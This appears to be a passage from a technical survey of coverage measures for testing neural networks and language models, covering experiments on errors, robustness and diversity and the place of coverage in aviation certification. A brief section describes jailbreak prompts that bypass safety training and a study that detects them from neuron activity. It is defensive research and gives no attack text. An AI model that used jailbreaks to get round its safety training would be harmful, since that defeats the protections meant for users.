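Top-*k* neuron coverage counts the neurons that were among the *k* most active in their layer on at least one test:

TKNC(*T*, *k*) = (neurons that were in their layer's top *k* at least once) / |*N*|

Ma and colleagues argue that the most active neurons in each layer indicate the network's main functions, so a thorough test suite should make more neurons rank among the most active in their layer. In the three-neuron network, *h*₁ is the most active neuron for every *x* above 0.50. The harmless input 0.9 and the failing input 0.51 therefore cover the same neuron.

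Ties can make the score meaningless. *DeepGini* describes a neuron as covered if its output is at least the *k*th highest in its layer. When *x* = 0.1, all three outputs are zero and tie for the highest, so the test gets 100% coverage without activating any neurons.

Ma and colleagues also count the different top-*k* patterns that tests produce, where a pattern lists the *k* most active neurons in each layer, from first to last. This is closer to path coverage, and they suggest that tests with more patterns are more likely to find defects. But in two large image networks, 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 different patterns even when *k* was 1, so for networks of this size, counting patterns is practically the same as counting tests.

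### Combinations of neurons and MC/DC

Software testers often check combinations of settings, because a program may handle two settings correctly on their own but fail when both are on. According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), the DeepCT method applies this idea to groups of *t* neurons in the same layer. The tests should produce every combination of on and off neurons within each group.

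Three neurons have eight on/off patterns, but only four can occur here because *h*₁ turns on first as the input increases, then *h*₂, then *h*₃. The tests 0.1, 0.502, 0.518 and 0.9 produce all four. Their scores are 0, 0.002, 0.002 and 0, so they all pass. The input 0.507 has the same pattern as 0.502 but fails.

*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adapts MC/DC from aviation software. Neurons in one layer play the part of conditions, and a neuron in the next layer plays the part of the decision that each of them must change on its own. In sign-sign coverage, the strictly on/off version, two tests *x*₁ and *x*₂ cover the pair of neurons (*a*, *b*) if

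- *a* is on for one test and off for the other
- every other neuron in *a*'s layer keeps its state
- *b* is on for one test and off for the other.

The score is the share of such pairs that the tests cover. Other versions accept a large enough change in a neuron's value instead of a switch between on and off. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* proves that sign-sign coverage is stronger than neuron coverage and claims that it leads to more intensive testing because it requires more tests.

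Sign-sign coverage finds the fault in the three-neuron network if we add a fourth "alarm" neuron that turns on when *s* exceeds 0.005. Covering the pair of *h*₁ and the alarm neuron takes two tests, such as 0.1 and 0.507, and the second one fails. Passing tests alone can't cover any of the three pairs, because the alarm neuron turns on only when the network fails.

However, a correct network would never turn the alarm neuron on, so its sign-sign coverage would be 0% no matter how many tests it passed. A tester who sees 0% can't tell whether the network is correct or the tests have missed the failing inputs. In deeper networks, most pairs lie between hidden layers, where a neuron switching on doesn't indicate an error.

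### Distance from the training data

*Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018) argues that networks are more likely to fail on unfamiliar inputs, so testers should measure how much each test input differs from the training data. Ordinary software testing has no close equivalent, because ordinary code has no training data.

Let *a*(*x*) be the list of neuron outputs for input *x*, usually from one chosen layer. The distance-based measure first finds the training example *p* that is closest to *x* and belongs to the class that the network predicts for *x*. It then finds the training example *q* that is closest to *p* and belongs to a different class:

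surprise(*x*) = distance from *a*(*x*) to *a*(*p*) / distance from *a*(*p*) to *a*(*q*)

The likelihood-based version estimates how densely the training examples lie around *a*(*x*) and takes the negative logarithm of that density, so rarer outputs get higher scores. For either version, surprise coverage divides the range from 0 to some upper limit into buckets and reports the share of buckets that the tests reach.

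All the training examples for the three-neuron network belong to one class, so only the distance to the nearest one matters. The failing input 0.51 gives outputs of 0.01, 0 and 0, which are 0.010 from the outputs for the training example 0.50. The outputs for the harmless input 0.91 are 0.017 from those for its nearest training example, because all three neurons differ by 0.01. A tester looking for the most surprising inputs would therefore prefer 0.91 to 0.51.

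If surprise values between 0 and 0.0173 are divided into ten buckets, the ten tests 0.9005, 0.9015 and so on up to 0.9095 reach every bucket. All ten pass, but they span less than 1% of the input range. Inputs that are far apart can have the same surprise, and they count the same towards surprise coverage.

### Paths that drive the decision

Neuron path coverage imitates path coverage but considers only the neurons that matter most to the output. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *NPC* that earlier measures have no clear connection with how a network decides. To identify the most important neurons, they use layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output and divides its score among the neurons of each layer according to their contributions.

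An input's critical decision path consists of the neurons with the highest relevance in each layer, taken in order until their total exceeds a chosen share of the score. Xie and colleagues find this path for every training example, group similar paths within each class, and merge each group into one typical path. For a new test, they compare its path with each typical path for the predicted class, layer by layer:

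*J* = (neurons in both paths) / (neurons in either path)

If a test's path uses neurons 1, 2 and 3 in some layer and the typical path uses neurons 2, 3, 4 and 5, *J* is 2/5. They divide the range of *J* into *m* buckets. For *c* classes, *g* groups per class and *l* layers, structure-based neuron path coverage is

SNPC(*T*) = (buckets reached) / (*c* × *g* × *l* × *m*)

A second version, activation-based neuron path coverage, uses the same formula but replaces *J* with a distance. It compares the outputs of the neurons on the typical path with those for the most similar training example in the group. Xie and colleagues compare the first version to a program's control flow (which statements run) and the second to its data flow (which values pass between them). They claim that higher coverage means the tests exercise more varied decision logic.

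These paths did matter to the networks' decisions. In the settings chosen for five networks, the paths contained on average 13% to 41% of the neurons in each layer. Setting those neurons to zero changed the prediction for 96% to 100% of the training inputs, while setting all the other neurons to zero changed it for at most 12.5%.

A neuron can be essential to both right and wrong answers, though. In the three-neuron network, the contributions to the score are *h*₁, −2*h*₂ and *h*₃. If these contributions are used as the relevance values, *h*₁ always has the highest value and is enough on its own. The critical path is then only *h*₁ for every input above 0.50, whether or not the network fails on it.

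### Spread within a layer

NLC, short for NeuraL Coverage, measures how widely the outputs of each layer vary across the test suite, and how much its neurons vary together. The covariance of two neurons *i* and *j* is the average, over all tests, of (*i*'s output − *i*'s mean) × (*j*'s output − *j*'s mean). Ren and colleagues give the measure as the sum of these values, ignoring minus signs, over every pair of neurons in each layer:

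NLC(*T*) = Σ |cov(*i*, *j*)|

The sum includes each neuron paired with itself. Unlike the other measures, this measure isn't a share of a fixed list, and it isn't modelled on any software measure. Its designers claimed that it works better because it reflects the distribution of a layer's outputs instead of treating neurons one by one.

For the three-neuron network, the tests 0 and 1 both pass and give an NLC of 0.54, the highest possible. Adding the failing test 0.51 lowers the NLC to 0.48, because a value between the extremes reduces the average spread. Code coverage measures, by contrast, cannot fall when a tester adds a test. A variant of NLC called NLC+ ignores any test that would reduce the spread, so it would discard the failing test. Ren and colleagues found that the NLC+ score depends on the order of the tests.

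### The cost on a large model

A language model has many more neurons, and it isn't obvious what should count as one. Ren and colleagues count the outputs of each attention module and each feed-forward module, including their intermediate outputs. By that definition, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 has about 745,000 neurons. Each neuron produces a separate output for each token (a word or piece of a word), and they average these outputs across tokens. Averaging can hide a strong reaction to a single token. For example, a neuron that outputs 5 on one token and 0 on the other 99 has an average of 0.05.

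The table estimates how much memory each measure would need for this model, at one bit per mark and four bytes per number.

| Measure | What the tool stores | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | One mark per neuron | 0.1 MB |
| Boundary coverage | Each neuron's range and two marks | 6 MB |
| Multisection coverage, *k* = 1,000 | Each neuron's range and 1,000 marks | 0.1 GB |
| Sign-sign coverage | One mark per pair of neurons in neighbouring layers | 0.5 GB |
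| NLC | One number per pair of neurons in the same layer | 22 GB |

Measuring neuron coverage takes little more computation than running the tests. The boundary and multisection measures also require running the training data through the network to record each neuron's range of activations. Llama-2's training data was about two trillion tokens, so a tester would have to use a sample. The smaller the sample, the more often ordinary text will produce activations outside the recorded ranges.

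NLC needs more memory than the model itself, which takes about 14 GB at two bytes per parameter. Sign-sign coverage needs less memory but far more computation, because it compares every test with every other test. By Ren and colleagues' formula, 5,000 tests would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ steps, or about five months at a trillion steps a second. Checking combinations of neurons is even less practical, because the widest layer in each block of Llama-2 has 11,008 neurons, which form about 222 billion groups of three.

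Surprise coverage is slow mainly because it compares each test with stored outputs from the training data. Neuron path coverage needs relevance propagation for every test and every training example. Xie and colleagues timed both on 1,000 tests of VGG-16, an image network they had trained on ten classes. The two surprise measures took 154 and 173 seconds and the two path measures took 120 and 203 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for neuron coverage. These times exclude the initial processing of the training data. Ren and colleagues left neuron path coverage out of their study of language models because relevance propagation is often impractical in testing and, in their view, suits only classifiers, not models that generate text.

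## Experiments on neural-network coverage

Coverage inside a neural network is worth measuring if a high score correlates with something testers care about. Researchers have found that coverage correlates only weakly or inconsistently with the errors that tests expose and with the network's robustness to small changes in its inputs. It correlates much more clearly with the variety of the tests.

### Natural and adversarial errors

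Most of the early support for these measures came from adversarial examples. Researchers measured the coverage of a set of ordinary images, then added adversarial versions and measured again. Coverage rose, which seemed to show that it responds to errors.

However, the enlarged set also contained more images. Extra images usually reach new neurons, or new parts of a neuron's range, even if the network classifies all of them correctly. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) looked at natural images instead. According to Xie and colleagues, Li's team found that the existing coverage measures could not distinguish between sets of equal size with different shares of misclassified images. Aghababaeyan and colleagues likewise describe several studies in which coverage correlated with errors when the tests included adversarial examples,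 but not when all the tests were natural inputs.

The likely reason is that coverage responds to unusual inputs. An attack alters an image in ways that rarely occur in real photographs, which can push neurons' outputs outside their normal range. An image that the network misreads without an attack usually comes from the same source as the training data. Suppose a neuron's output ranged from 0 to 5 in training. A 7 that somebody wrote like a 1 might make the neuron output 3, as hundreds of correctly read digits do, while an adversarial 7 might make it output 6. The network misreads both, but only the adversarial image raises boundary coverage.

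Which result matters depends on what the network is used for. People who write malicious files will try to get them past a network that screens files, but the main problem for a network that reads postcodes is bad handwriting.

### Robustness across a hundred networks

Dong and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on robustness. They trained 25 image networks, 14 on handwritten digits and 11 on small colour photographs. They then attacked each network in three ways and retrained it separately on the results of each attack, for a total of 100 networks, including the originals. The work took more than 6,100 hours on graphics processors.

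The study compared eight kinds of coverage with two estimates of robustness. The first, the CLEVER score, estimates how much an image must change before the network's answer could change, so a higher score means a more robust network. The second is a Lipschitz bound for the whole network.

Neuron coverage had Kendall correlations between −0.16 and −0.29 with the CLEVER scores. At −0.29, the network with higher coverage was less robust in about 65% of pairs. Neuron coverage had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz bound. Strong neuron activation coverage was the only measure with a positive correlation, which was weak and appeared only for the colour photographs.

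These correlations are across networks, not test suites, because every network for a given task received the same test images. If 10,000 digits activate 60% of the neurons in one network and 80% in another, the difference comes from the networks. A tester usually has one network and wants to know whether the tests are good enough. Dong and colleagues' result is about as informative for that question as running one test suite on many programs and comparing their coverage.

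The second analysis is more relevant to testers. It compared how much the adversarial examples raised each network's coverage with how much the network's robustness changed after retraining, using 42 comparisons for digits and 33 for photographs. The only significant correlations were negative, between top-*k* coverage and the CLEVER scores for photographs.

With 42 comparisons, a Kendall correlation has to be above about 0.21 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed a weak benefit from coverage. It did detect other relationships. For the photographs, the gain in robustness correlated moderately with the share of original correct answers a network kept after retraining. The changes in robustness were therefore not all noise, and a strong effect of coverage would probably have been visible.

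### Retraining on tests that raise coverage

When a test exposes a fault in ordinary software, a programmer can repair the faulty line, whereas developers of neural networks usually retrain the network on the failing inputs. If coverage identifies the most valuable tests, retraining on tests that raise coverage should improve a network more than retraining on other tests.

Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) tested whether networks improve when retrained on data with higher coverage. They used DeepHunter, a program that alters images, for example by rotating, blurring or brightening them, and uses coverage to guide the search for errors. They made a series of training sets with increasing coverage and retrained a network on each. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with more networks and larger images.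 They confirmed that the retrained networks did not get steadily better as coverage rose. Steady improvement is a demanding standard, because retraining involves chance and even a real upward trend will have dips.

In a more direct test, Yang and colleagues altered training images with DeepHunter, kept the ones that the network misclassified, and separated those that raised coverage from those that didn't. They then retrained networks on each group. Both groups consisted entirely of misclassified images, so a benefit from raising coverage should have appeared as a difference between the retrained networks. They compared the networks on eleven measures of quality, which mostly describe how a network responds to adversarial examples and how much an attacker must change an image to fool it. None of the differences was statistically significant, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487.

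Yang and colleagues could still have missed a moderate benefit. They report the p-values but not the size of the differences. Several p-values are identical, which suggests that each group had few networks. Their procedure also doesn't ensure that the two groups contain the same number of images.

They also compared DeepHunter with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly nudges an image's pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error. PGD and a simpler version of it exposed significantly more errors than DeepHunter (p < 0.001). This is unsurprising, because PGD searches for errors directly, while DeepHunter searches for new neuron activity and finds errors incidentally.

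However, the two methods found different errors. After retraining on the gradient attacks, networks became less accurate on DeepHunter's images (p = 0.024). Yan and colleagues had attributed a similar result to changes such as rotation and blurring, which the gradient attacks can't make because they only change pixel values. But when Yang and colleagues limited DeepHunter to simple pixel changes such as brightness and noise, retraining on the gradient attacks helped no more than it had with the full set of changes. A tester who uses only PGD would therefore miss some failures. Images altered at random might have exposed the same failures, though, so coverage may not be the reason DeepHunter found them.

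Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tried to raise coverage during an attack. As Yang and colleagues describe the experiment, it gave PGD a second goal, to activate more neurons, and the attack then became worse at finding adversarial examples. If high coverage led towards errors, the second goal should have reduced the attack's success only a little.

Harel-Canada and colleagues also checked how natural the test images looked and how evenly the network's answers were spread across the classes. If a digit reader answers "3" to nearly every image in a test set, a tester learns little about the other digits. According to Xie and colleagues, neuron coverage had no strong or positive correlation with the number of defects found, the naturalness of the images or the balance of the answers.

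### Counting faults instead of wrong answers

Many of these experiments count misclassified inputs, which can be a poor guide to how much the tests have revealed. For example, 30 misread sevens with a bar through the stem may all reflect one problem. Aghababaeyan and colleagues therefore counted clusters of similar errors. One of their digit-reading networks misclassified 9,270 training and test images. They set aside the images that fitted no cluster and grouped the rest into 85 clusters. Across six combinations of network and dataset, the number of clusters ranged from 85 to 187.

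To check that a cluster corresponds to one fault, they took the ten largest clusters of misclassified images for each of two networks. For each cluster, they retrained the network on 85% of the images and tested it on the remaining 15%. The retrained networks correctly classified an average of 67% and 69% of these held-out images, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other clusters.

This supports the grouping, although images in a cluster look alike, and training on an image usually helps with similar ones. The gains on other clusters may partly come from retraining itself. These clusters contained only images that the old network got wrong, and a network retrained without extra images could get some of them right because it makes somewhat different mistakes.

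Aghababaeyan and colleagues then drew 60 random sets of natural images at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000. For each set, they measured seven kinds of coverage and counted the clusters that it hit. They also measured how diverse the images were, without using the network under test. A separate, ready-trained network turned each image into a list of numbers that describe features such as shapes and colours. If *V* is the table of these numbers, with one row for each image, then

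geometric diversity = det(*V V*ᵀ)

which is the squared volume that the rows span. For two rows of length 1 at an angle θ to each other, it equals sin² θ. Two identical images have an angle of 0° and a diversity of 0. At 30° the diversity is 0.25, and at 90° it reaches 1.

The table shows the rank correlations with the number of clusters for a 12-layer network that classifies small photographs. With 60 sets, a correlation needs to be about 0.25 to be statistically significant.

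| Measure | 100 images | 200 images | 300 images | 400 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Neuron coverage | −0.22 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Multisection coverage | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.12 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| Boundary coverage | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Top-*k* coverage | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

Top-*k* coverage did about as well as diversity at three of the five set sizes but had no correlation at 1,000 images. Results for the other networks were just as erratic. For one digit reader, the correlation for boundary coverage was −0.30 with sets of 100 images and 0.32 with sets of 200. With so many comparisons, a few will be significant by chance. A measure whose correlation changes sign between set sizes is also of little use to a tester.

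Diversity was more consistent, but a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variation in ranks. The correlation may also be inflated, because Aghababaeyan and colleagues used the same pretrained network to measure diversity and to cluster the errors. Sets with more varied features might hit more clusters for that reason alone. To check, they clustered all the test images, correctly classified or not, and tested whether sets that hit more of these general clusters also hit more fault clusters. They found no significant positive correlation in eight comparisons. This makes the problem less likely, but measuring diversity with a second set of features not used for the clustering would have been a stronger check.

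In preliminary experiments, Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no significant correlation between the rate of misclassified images and either diversity or coverage. The advantage of diversity therefore depends on counting faults by cluster.

Their networks also made unusually many errors. The digit reader LeNet-5 was 87.9% accurate in their study and 98.9% in Yang and colleagues'. A more accurate network would make far fewer errors in a set of 100 images, so any relationship would be harder to detect.

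### Newer measures

Designers of newer measures responded by trying to connect coverage more closely with what a network does. Xie and colleagues evaluated neuron path coverage on four image datasets. They report that the structure-based version, which compares the neurons on each decision path, could distinguish test sets of equal size with different numbers of natural errors, which the older measures had failed to do. The activation-based version, which compares the neurons' outputs, was higher for test sets that produced a more balanced spread of answers.

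NLC measures the spread of outputs within a layer, and its designers also reported good results. So did Ji, Ma and colleagues (2023) for causal coverage, which is the share of connections between neurons in neighbouring layers that somebody could infer from the neurons' outputs on the test suite alone. If a layer pair has 1,000 connections and 17 can be inferred, coverage is 1.7%. The idea is that varied tests make more of the network's internal cause and effect visible.

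Ren and colleagues tested NLC and causal coverage independently, on language models instead of image networks. They did not test path coverage, so their experiments neither confirm nor contradict Xie and colleagues' results.

### Language models and harmless noise

Ren and colleagues tested seven coverage measures, counting NLC and its variant NLC+ separately, on six language models and six datasets. The models ranged from a small version of BERT with 12 million parameters to Llama-2 with 7 billion. Four of the tasks were classification, such as deciding whether a review is positive, and two required the model to write text. Because some measures have adjustable settings, each model had 11 results rather than seven.

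Their first experiment dealt with the flaw in the early studies, where adding adversarial examples also made the test set larger. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, and made two more sets of 5,000 by changing letters or words in the originals. The changes made the model give a wrong answer in the adversarial set but not in the noisy set. For example, changing "How" to "Htow" in a question left the model's answer correct, while changing "medicine" to "medicwne" made it wrong.

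If coverage detects errors, adding the adversarial texts should raise it much more than adding the noisy ones. The table gives the average changes for decoder-only models, the type that includes Llama-2 and most chatbots. A change of 0.01 is one percentage point, except for NLC and NLC+, which aren't percentages.

| Measure | Change after adding noisy texts | Change after adding adversarial texts |
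|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 0.019 | 0.041 |
| Multisection coverage, *k* = 100 | 0.038 | 0.042 |
| Boundary coverage | 0.216 | 0.221 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 0.218 | 0.226 |
| NLC | −0.019 | −0.013 |
| NLC+ | 0.025 | 0.018 |
| Causal coverage | 0.001 | 0.006 |

Adversarial texts raised boundary coverage by 22.1 percentage points, but noisy texts raised it by 21.6 points without causing any errors. The rise with adversarial texts is therefore weak evidence that higher coverage is linked to errors.

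Ren and colleagues conclude that errors added, on average, only 0.32 percentage points more coverage than noise. They also give the figure as 0.28, and the changes they list for all models and settings average 0.23. If the difference is 0.23 points, harmless noise accounts for about 95% of the rise that adversarial texts produce.

The small extra rise was probably real, since it was statistically significant in 16 of the 33 comparisons. But Ren and colleagues based each comparison on five samples of the same data, and even a consistent difference can be too small to be useful. A tester who sees coverage rise by 22 points can't tell from that rise whether the new texts contain 5,000 errors or none.

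Two results in the table are more favourable to coverage. With a threshold of 0.75, neuron coverage rose about twice as much for adversarial texts as for noisy ones. Causal coverage rose several times as much for adversarial texts, though from a very low base. Both differences were smaller in the other types of model. In encoder-only models such as BERT, neuron coverage rose by 0.026 for adversarial texts and 0.024 for noisy ones, while causal coverage rose by 0.010 and 0.007 respectively.

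Adding adversarial texts to the original set lowered NLC for every classification model and every attack, just as adding the failing test lowered it in the three-neuron network. NLC+ sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and neither measure differed significantly between errors and noise. These results give no reason to rely on NLC for testing language models, though they don't disprove what its designers found for other kinds of network.

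### Variety of the tests

Coverage reflected the variety of the tests much better. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts with a set of equal size made by slightly altering a small number of them. They also made a larger set of altered copies, which they expected to rank between the other two. Coverage put the three sets in the expected order in 26 of the 33 classification results and 18 of the 22 text-writing results, or 44 of 55 in total (Ren and colleagues print 56). A random order would be right about one time in six.

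Next, they varied the categories. One set had 2,500 texts from a single category, such as positive reviews. Another had 5,000 from the same category, and a third had 2,500 from each of two categories. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of the 33 results. For Llama-2, doubling the number of texts from one category raised boundary coverage only from 31.3% to 32.7%, but it was 45.0% when half of the 5,000 texts came from a second category.

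Causal coverage gave the expected order every time in both experiments. NLC and NLC+ were least reliable with altered copies (4 of 10 results correct) but did well with categories (5 of 6). Low thresholds also caused failures. At a threshold of 0.25, the original texts already activated all of BERT's neurons, so neuron coverage could not rise.

These findings seem to conflict with a result from Aghababaeyan and colleagues, who found that coverage did not correlate with diversity in sets of natural images. But they compared random sets from one source, which differ only slightly in diversity, while Ren and colleagues compared sets that differ greatly. Coverage can probably detect that a test set consists of copies, but it probably can't rank two reasonable sets by diversity.

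A tester may be able to notice such large differences without looking inside the model. Counting near-duplicate texts would expose the altered copies, and counting labels would show that a category is missing. Coverage would be more useful if it revealed gaps that these simple checks miss, but the experiments don't test whether it does.

### Searching for errors with coverage

Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide the search for new tests. They began with 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 altered versions by swapping synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words. The guided search kept any text that raised coverage and altered it again. The researchers compared this search with random changes to the original texts.

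| Method | Adversarial texts among 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Random changes | 1,589 |
| Guided by neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Guided by strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Guided by boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 |

Neuron coverage alone found 15 more adversarial texts than random changes did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All three measures together found 456 more, an increase of 29%, or 4.56 percentage points. The study's introduction gives the gain as 3.35 points, but the counts work out to 4.56.

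This is the best result for coverage in the study, but it has two possible explanations that don't involve coverage. One is that the guided search altered some texts repeatedly, so they could differ more from the originals than texts in the random search did. Heavily altered texts are more likely to cause model errors, regardless of coverage. A fairer comparison would let the random search alter texts repeatedly too.

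Guidance with all three measures also took about 265 seconds. The random search, at its existing success rate, would need about 2,870 more attempts to find 456 more adversarial texts, or about 11 attempts a second for 265 seconds. A small classification model on a modern graphics processor can run faster than that, so the random search might have found at least as many adversarial texts in the same time.

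In the text-writing tasks, Ren and colleagues measured how much the altered inputs lowered BLEU, a score for how closely a model's text matches a reference text. Random changes lowered it by 7.1% and guided changes by 10.7%, but the guided search took more than two hours. The objection about repeated changes applies here too.

### Jailbreaks and interpretable features

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to bypass a language model's safety training. Zhou, Li and colleagues presented evidence at the 2025 International Conference on Software Engineering that jailbreaks and ordinary prompts produce different neuron coverage, and they used the difference to detect jailbreaks.

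This could make neuron activity useful as an alarm while a model is running, but it is weaker evidence that high coverage means thorough testing. Jailbreaks are often long and oddly worded, and Ren and colleagues' results suggest that odd wording alone can raise coverage. A more informative test would compare jailbreaks with harmless prompts that are just as strange, such as a long role-play that ends with a request for a cake recipe.

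Counting interpretable features could suit language models better than counting neurons. Researchers can train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. People can often work out what a feature responds to, such as legal citations or questions about medicines. If no prompt activated the feature for medicines, a tester would know what kind of test to add, but testers usually can't tell this from an inactive neuron.

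Feature coverage would still miss what the model has not learned, just as code coverage misses code that was never written. If a model never learned that two medicines are dangerous together, it may have no feature for the combination, and the tests could activate every feature without including that combination. A feature for medicines would also count as covered whether the model's answer was safe or harmful.

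### How these experiments compare with those on software

"Effectiveness" means something different in nearly every experiment, which makes it hard to combine the results.

| Study | What coverage should predict | How the study handled the number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Inozemtseva and Holmes (software) | Share of mutants killed | Varied it, then fixed it |
| Chen and colleagues (software) | Detection of real faults | Chose tests by coverage and compared them with equally large random suites |
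| Dong and colleagues | Robustness of a network | Gave every network for a task the same test images |
| Yang and colleagues | Quality of a network after retraining | Did not equalise the two groups |
| Aghababaeyan and colleagues | Clusters of similar errors | Fixed it at five sizes |
| Ren and colleagues | Errors, variety and success in finding new errors | Added equal numbers of adversarial and noisy texts |

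Ren and colleagues' experiment with noisy texts also reversed the order of most software experiments, which measure coverage and then count failures. They started with inputs they knew would fail and measured the change in coverage. The closest software result is from Just and colleagues, who found that tests written to expose real faults raised statement coverage in only 46% of cases.

The mathematical limit that Chen and colleagues identified applies to correlations with a yes/no outcome, such as whether a suite detects one fault. It doesn't explain the low correlations in the network studies, because robustness scores and numbers of clusters can take many values.

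Two other problems do carry over to Aghababaeyan and colleagues' experiment. Random sets of equal size tend to have similar coverage, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. Chance also strongly affects the results for small sets. At 88% accuracy, a set of 100 images contains about 12 errors, so two or three more or fewer can noticeably change the number of clusters it hits. But both problems also affected diversity, which still had a fairly steady correlation, so they can't fully explain why coverage did worse.

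A closer equivalent of Chen and colleagues' software experiment would compare how many distinct faults are exposed by natural images chosen by coverage and by a random set of the same size. In this kind of comparison for ordinary software, tests chosen by coverage exposed more distinct faults. Ren and colleagues' guided search is the nearest of these network experiments, but it used artificially altered texts and counted errors without checking how many were distinct.

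Fixing the number of tests is also more reasonable for networks than for software, where that number is a poor measure of effort. Somebody usually has to label each new image before it can be used to test an image network, so the labelling effort grows roughly in proportion to the number of images. A tester who can label only 1,000 images needs to know which 1,000 to choose, and a coverage measure that can't rank sets of that size is of little help.

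## Coverage in the certification of software and learned systems

Unlike most software companies, aviation regulators require coverage to check tests that engineers have already derived from written requirements, rather than to predict how many faults remain. Trained networks lack a link between requirements and code, so newer rules for learned systems mostly require developers to cover the data or the operating conditions instead.

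### What DO-178C requires

DO-178C, published in 2011 by the American standards body RTCA, is the main standard for software on civil aircraft. It sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a failure could have.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Code coverage required |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | Statement coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC |
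| B | Hazardous, such as fatal injuries to a few people | Statement coverage and decision coverage |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | Statement coverage |
| D | Minor | None, but tests must still cover the main requirements |
| E | No effect on safety | None |

At levels A to C, engineers must also show that their tests exercised how parts of the program pass data to each other and trigger each other. A connection of this kind failed on the Mars Climate Orbiter. *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015) describes this analysis as having long been difficult because few tools supported it.

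Engineers first write tests for every requirement, then measure how much of the code those tests ran. Rapita Systems, a company that sells testing tools, explains that a result below 100% can mean one of four things, and that each calls for action:

- The tests are incomplete, so the team adds a test for an existing requirement.
- A requirement is missing, so the team writes it down and tests it.
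- The code has no purpose, so the team removes it.
- The code is switched off on this aircraft, perhaps because it serves another model, so the team shows that it can't run by accident.

The train fare function shows why both steps are necessary. Tests derived from the railway's rules would catch the forgotten words "or student", which coverage alone can't reveal. But suppose the programmer had also left in two lines that make the ticket free for anyone aged 99, as a shortcut for trying out the program. No rule mentions that age, so these tests would probably never run the second line, and the coverage report would show that it had not been run.

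MC/DC extends the same check to conditions inside a decision. If the programmer had written "age < 18 or student or staff" and no rule mentioned staff, the tests could run every statement and make the decision both true and false without including a member of staff. But they could not reach full MC/DC, because no test would show "staff" changing the fare on its own.

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, gives these same two purposes for coverage analysis: to measure how complete the requirements-based tests are, and to help show that the software does nothing unintended. Neither purpose involves predicting the number of faults. LDRA, another company that sells coverage tools, goes further in *DO-178C Structural Coverage Analysis* and says the analysis demonstrates that the tests are effective, but a complete set of tests can still miss faults.

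NASA requires 100% MC/DC for its safety-critical components, and its handbook claims that this "ensures thorough testing of all execution paths". That is wrong even for the fare function, where three tests achieve full MC/DC but miss one of the four paths, the one for an adult non-student with a fare above 100.

### Is MC/DC worth its cost?

Critics say there is little evidence that MC/DC finds enough additional faults to justify the work. Inozemtseva and Holmes raised this doubt after their experiment with random test suites.

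The best-known study supporting MC/DC examined one system, the software that kept the small scientific satellite HETE-2 pointing in the right direction (Dupuy and Leveson, 2000). Dupuy and Leveson ran functional tests first and then added tests to reach full MC/DC. The added tests exposed important errors that the functional tests had missed, including some that a weaker kind of coverage would not have revealed. The MC/DC work took about 40% of the total testing time. Dupuy and Leveson didn't compare these tests with an equal effort spent on something else, so the study doesn't show whether MC/DC was the best use of that time.

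In 2015, Gay, Staats and colleagues compared test suites that a program generated only to satisfy coverage measures such as MC/DC with random suites of the same size. The random suites often found as many faults, and sometimes more. Coverage worked better as a supplement to random testing. Random suites reduced to a subset that preserved their coverage found up to 13.5% more faults than suites generated specifically for coverage.

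Defenders of DO-178C can reply that it uses coverage to check tests that engineers wrote for another reason, and that a study of fault detection leaves out part of the benefit, because finding an unnecessary condition is useful even if it has never caused a failure. Both replies are reasonable, but they support MC/DC only as a check on requirements and tests, and don't show how much safer it makes an aircraft. The safety record of airliners can't show this either, because DO-178C also requires reviews, independent checks and careful records, and nobody has certified similar aircraft with and without MC/DC.

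### Weights without requirements

Suppose engineers train a network to find runways in camera images, and their tests never activate one of its neurons. In ordinary software, they could read the untested code and decide which of the four explanations applied. With a neuron, they can't tell whether it is useless or helps the network recognise a runway in snow. If they removed it, the network might still pass the tests but miss a runway in winter.

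Full neuron coverage wouldn't help much either. In ordinary code, an engineer can ask which requirement each line serves. In the network, the engineers could link every weight to one broad requirement, such as "find the runway in 99% of images", but the link would be the same for useful and harmful weights, so it wouldn't reveal anything unintended. The three-neuron network raised false alarms even though all its neurons also took part in harmless calculations.

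In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) accepts that engineers may not be able to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by breaking requirements down into smaller ones, as they do for conventional systems. It adds that nobody can separate a model's behaviour from the data and training process behind it.

DO-178C still works for the ordinary code that runs the network. That code loads the weights, multiplies numbers and passes on the results, and it has requirements like any other program. But Pei and colleagues showed that a few inputs can execute all of it.

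### EASA's alternative to code coverage

EASA published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. EASA expects developers to follow existing software guidance for the code that runs a trained model. For the model, developers must define the operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work, and use this definition to choose the data. EASA's objectives for the model include no target for neuron coverage.

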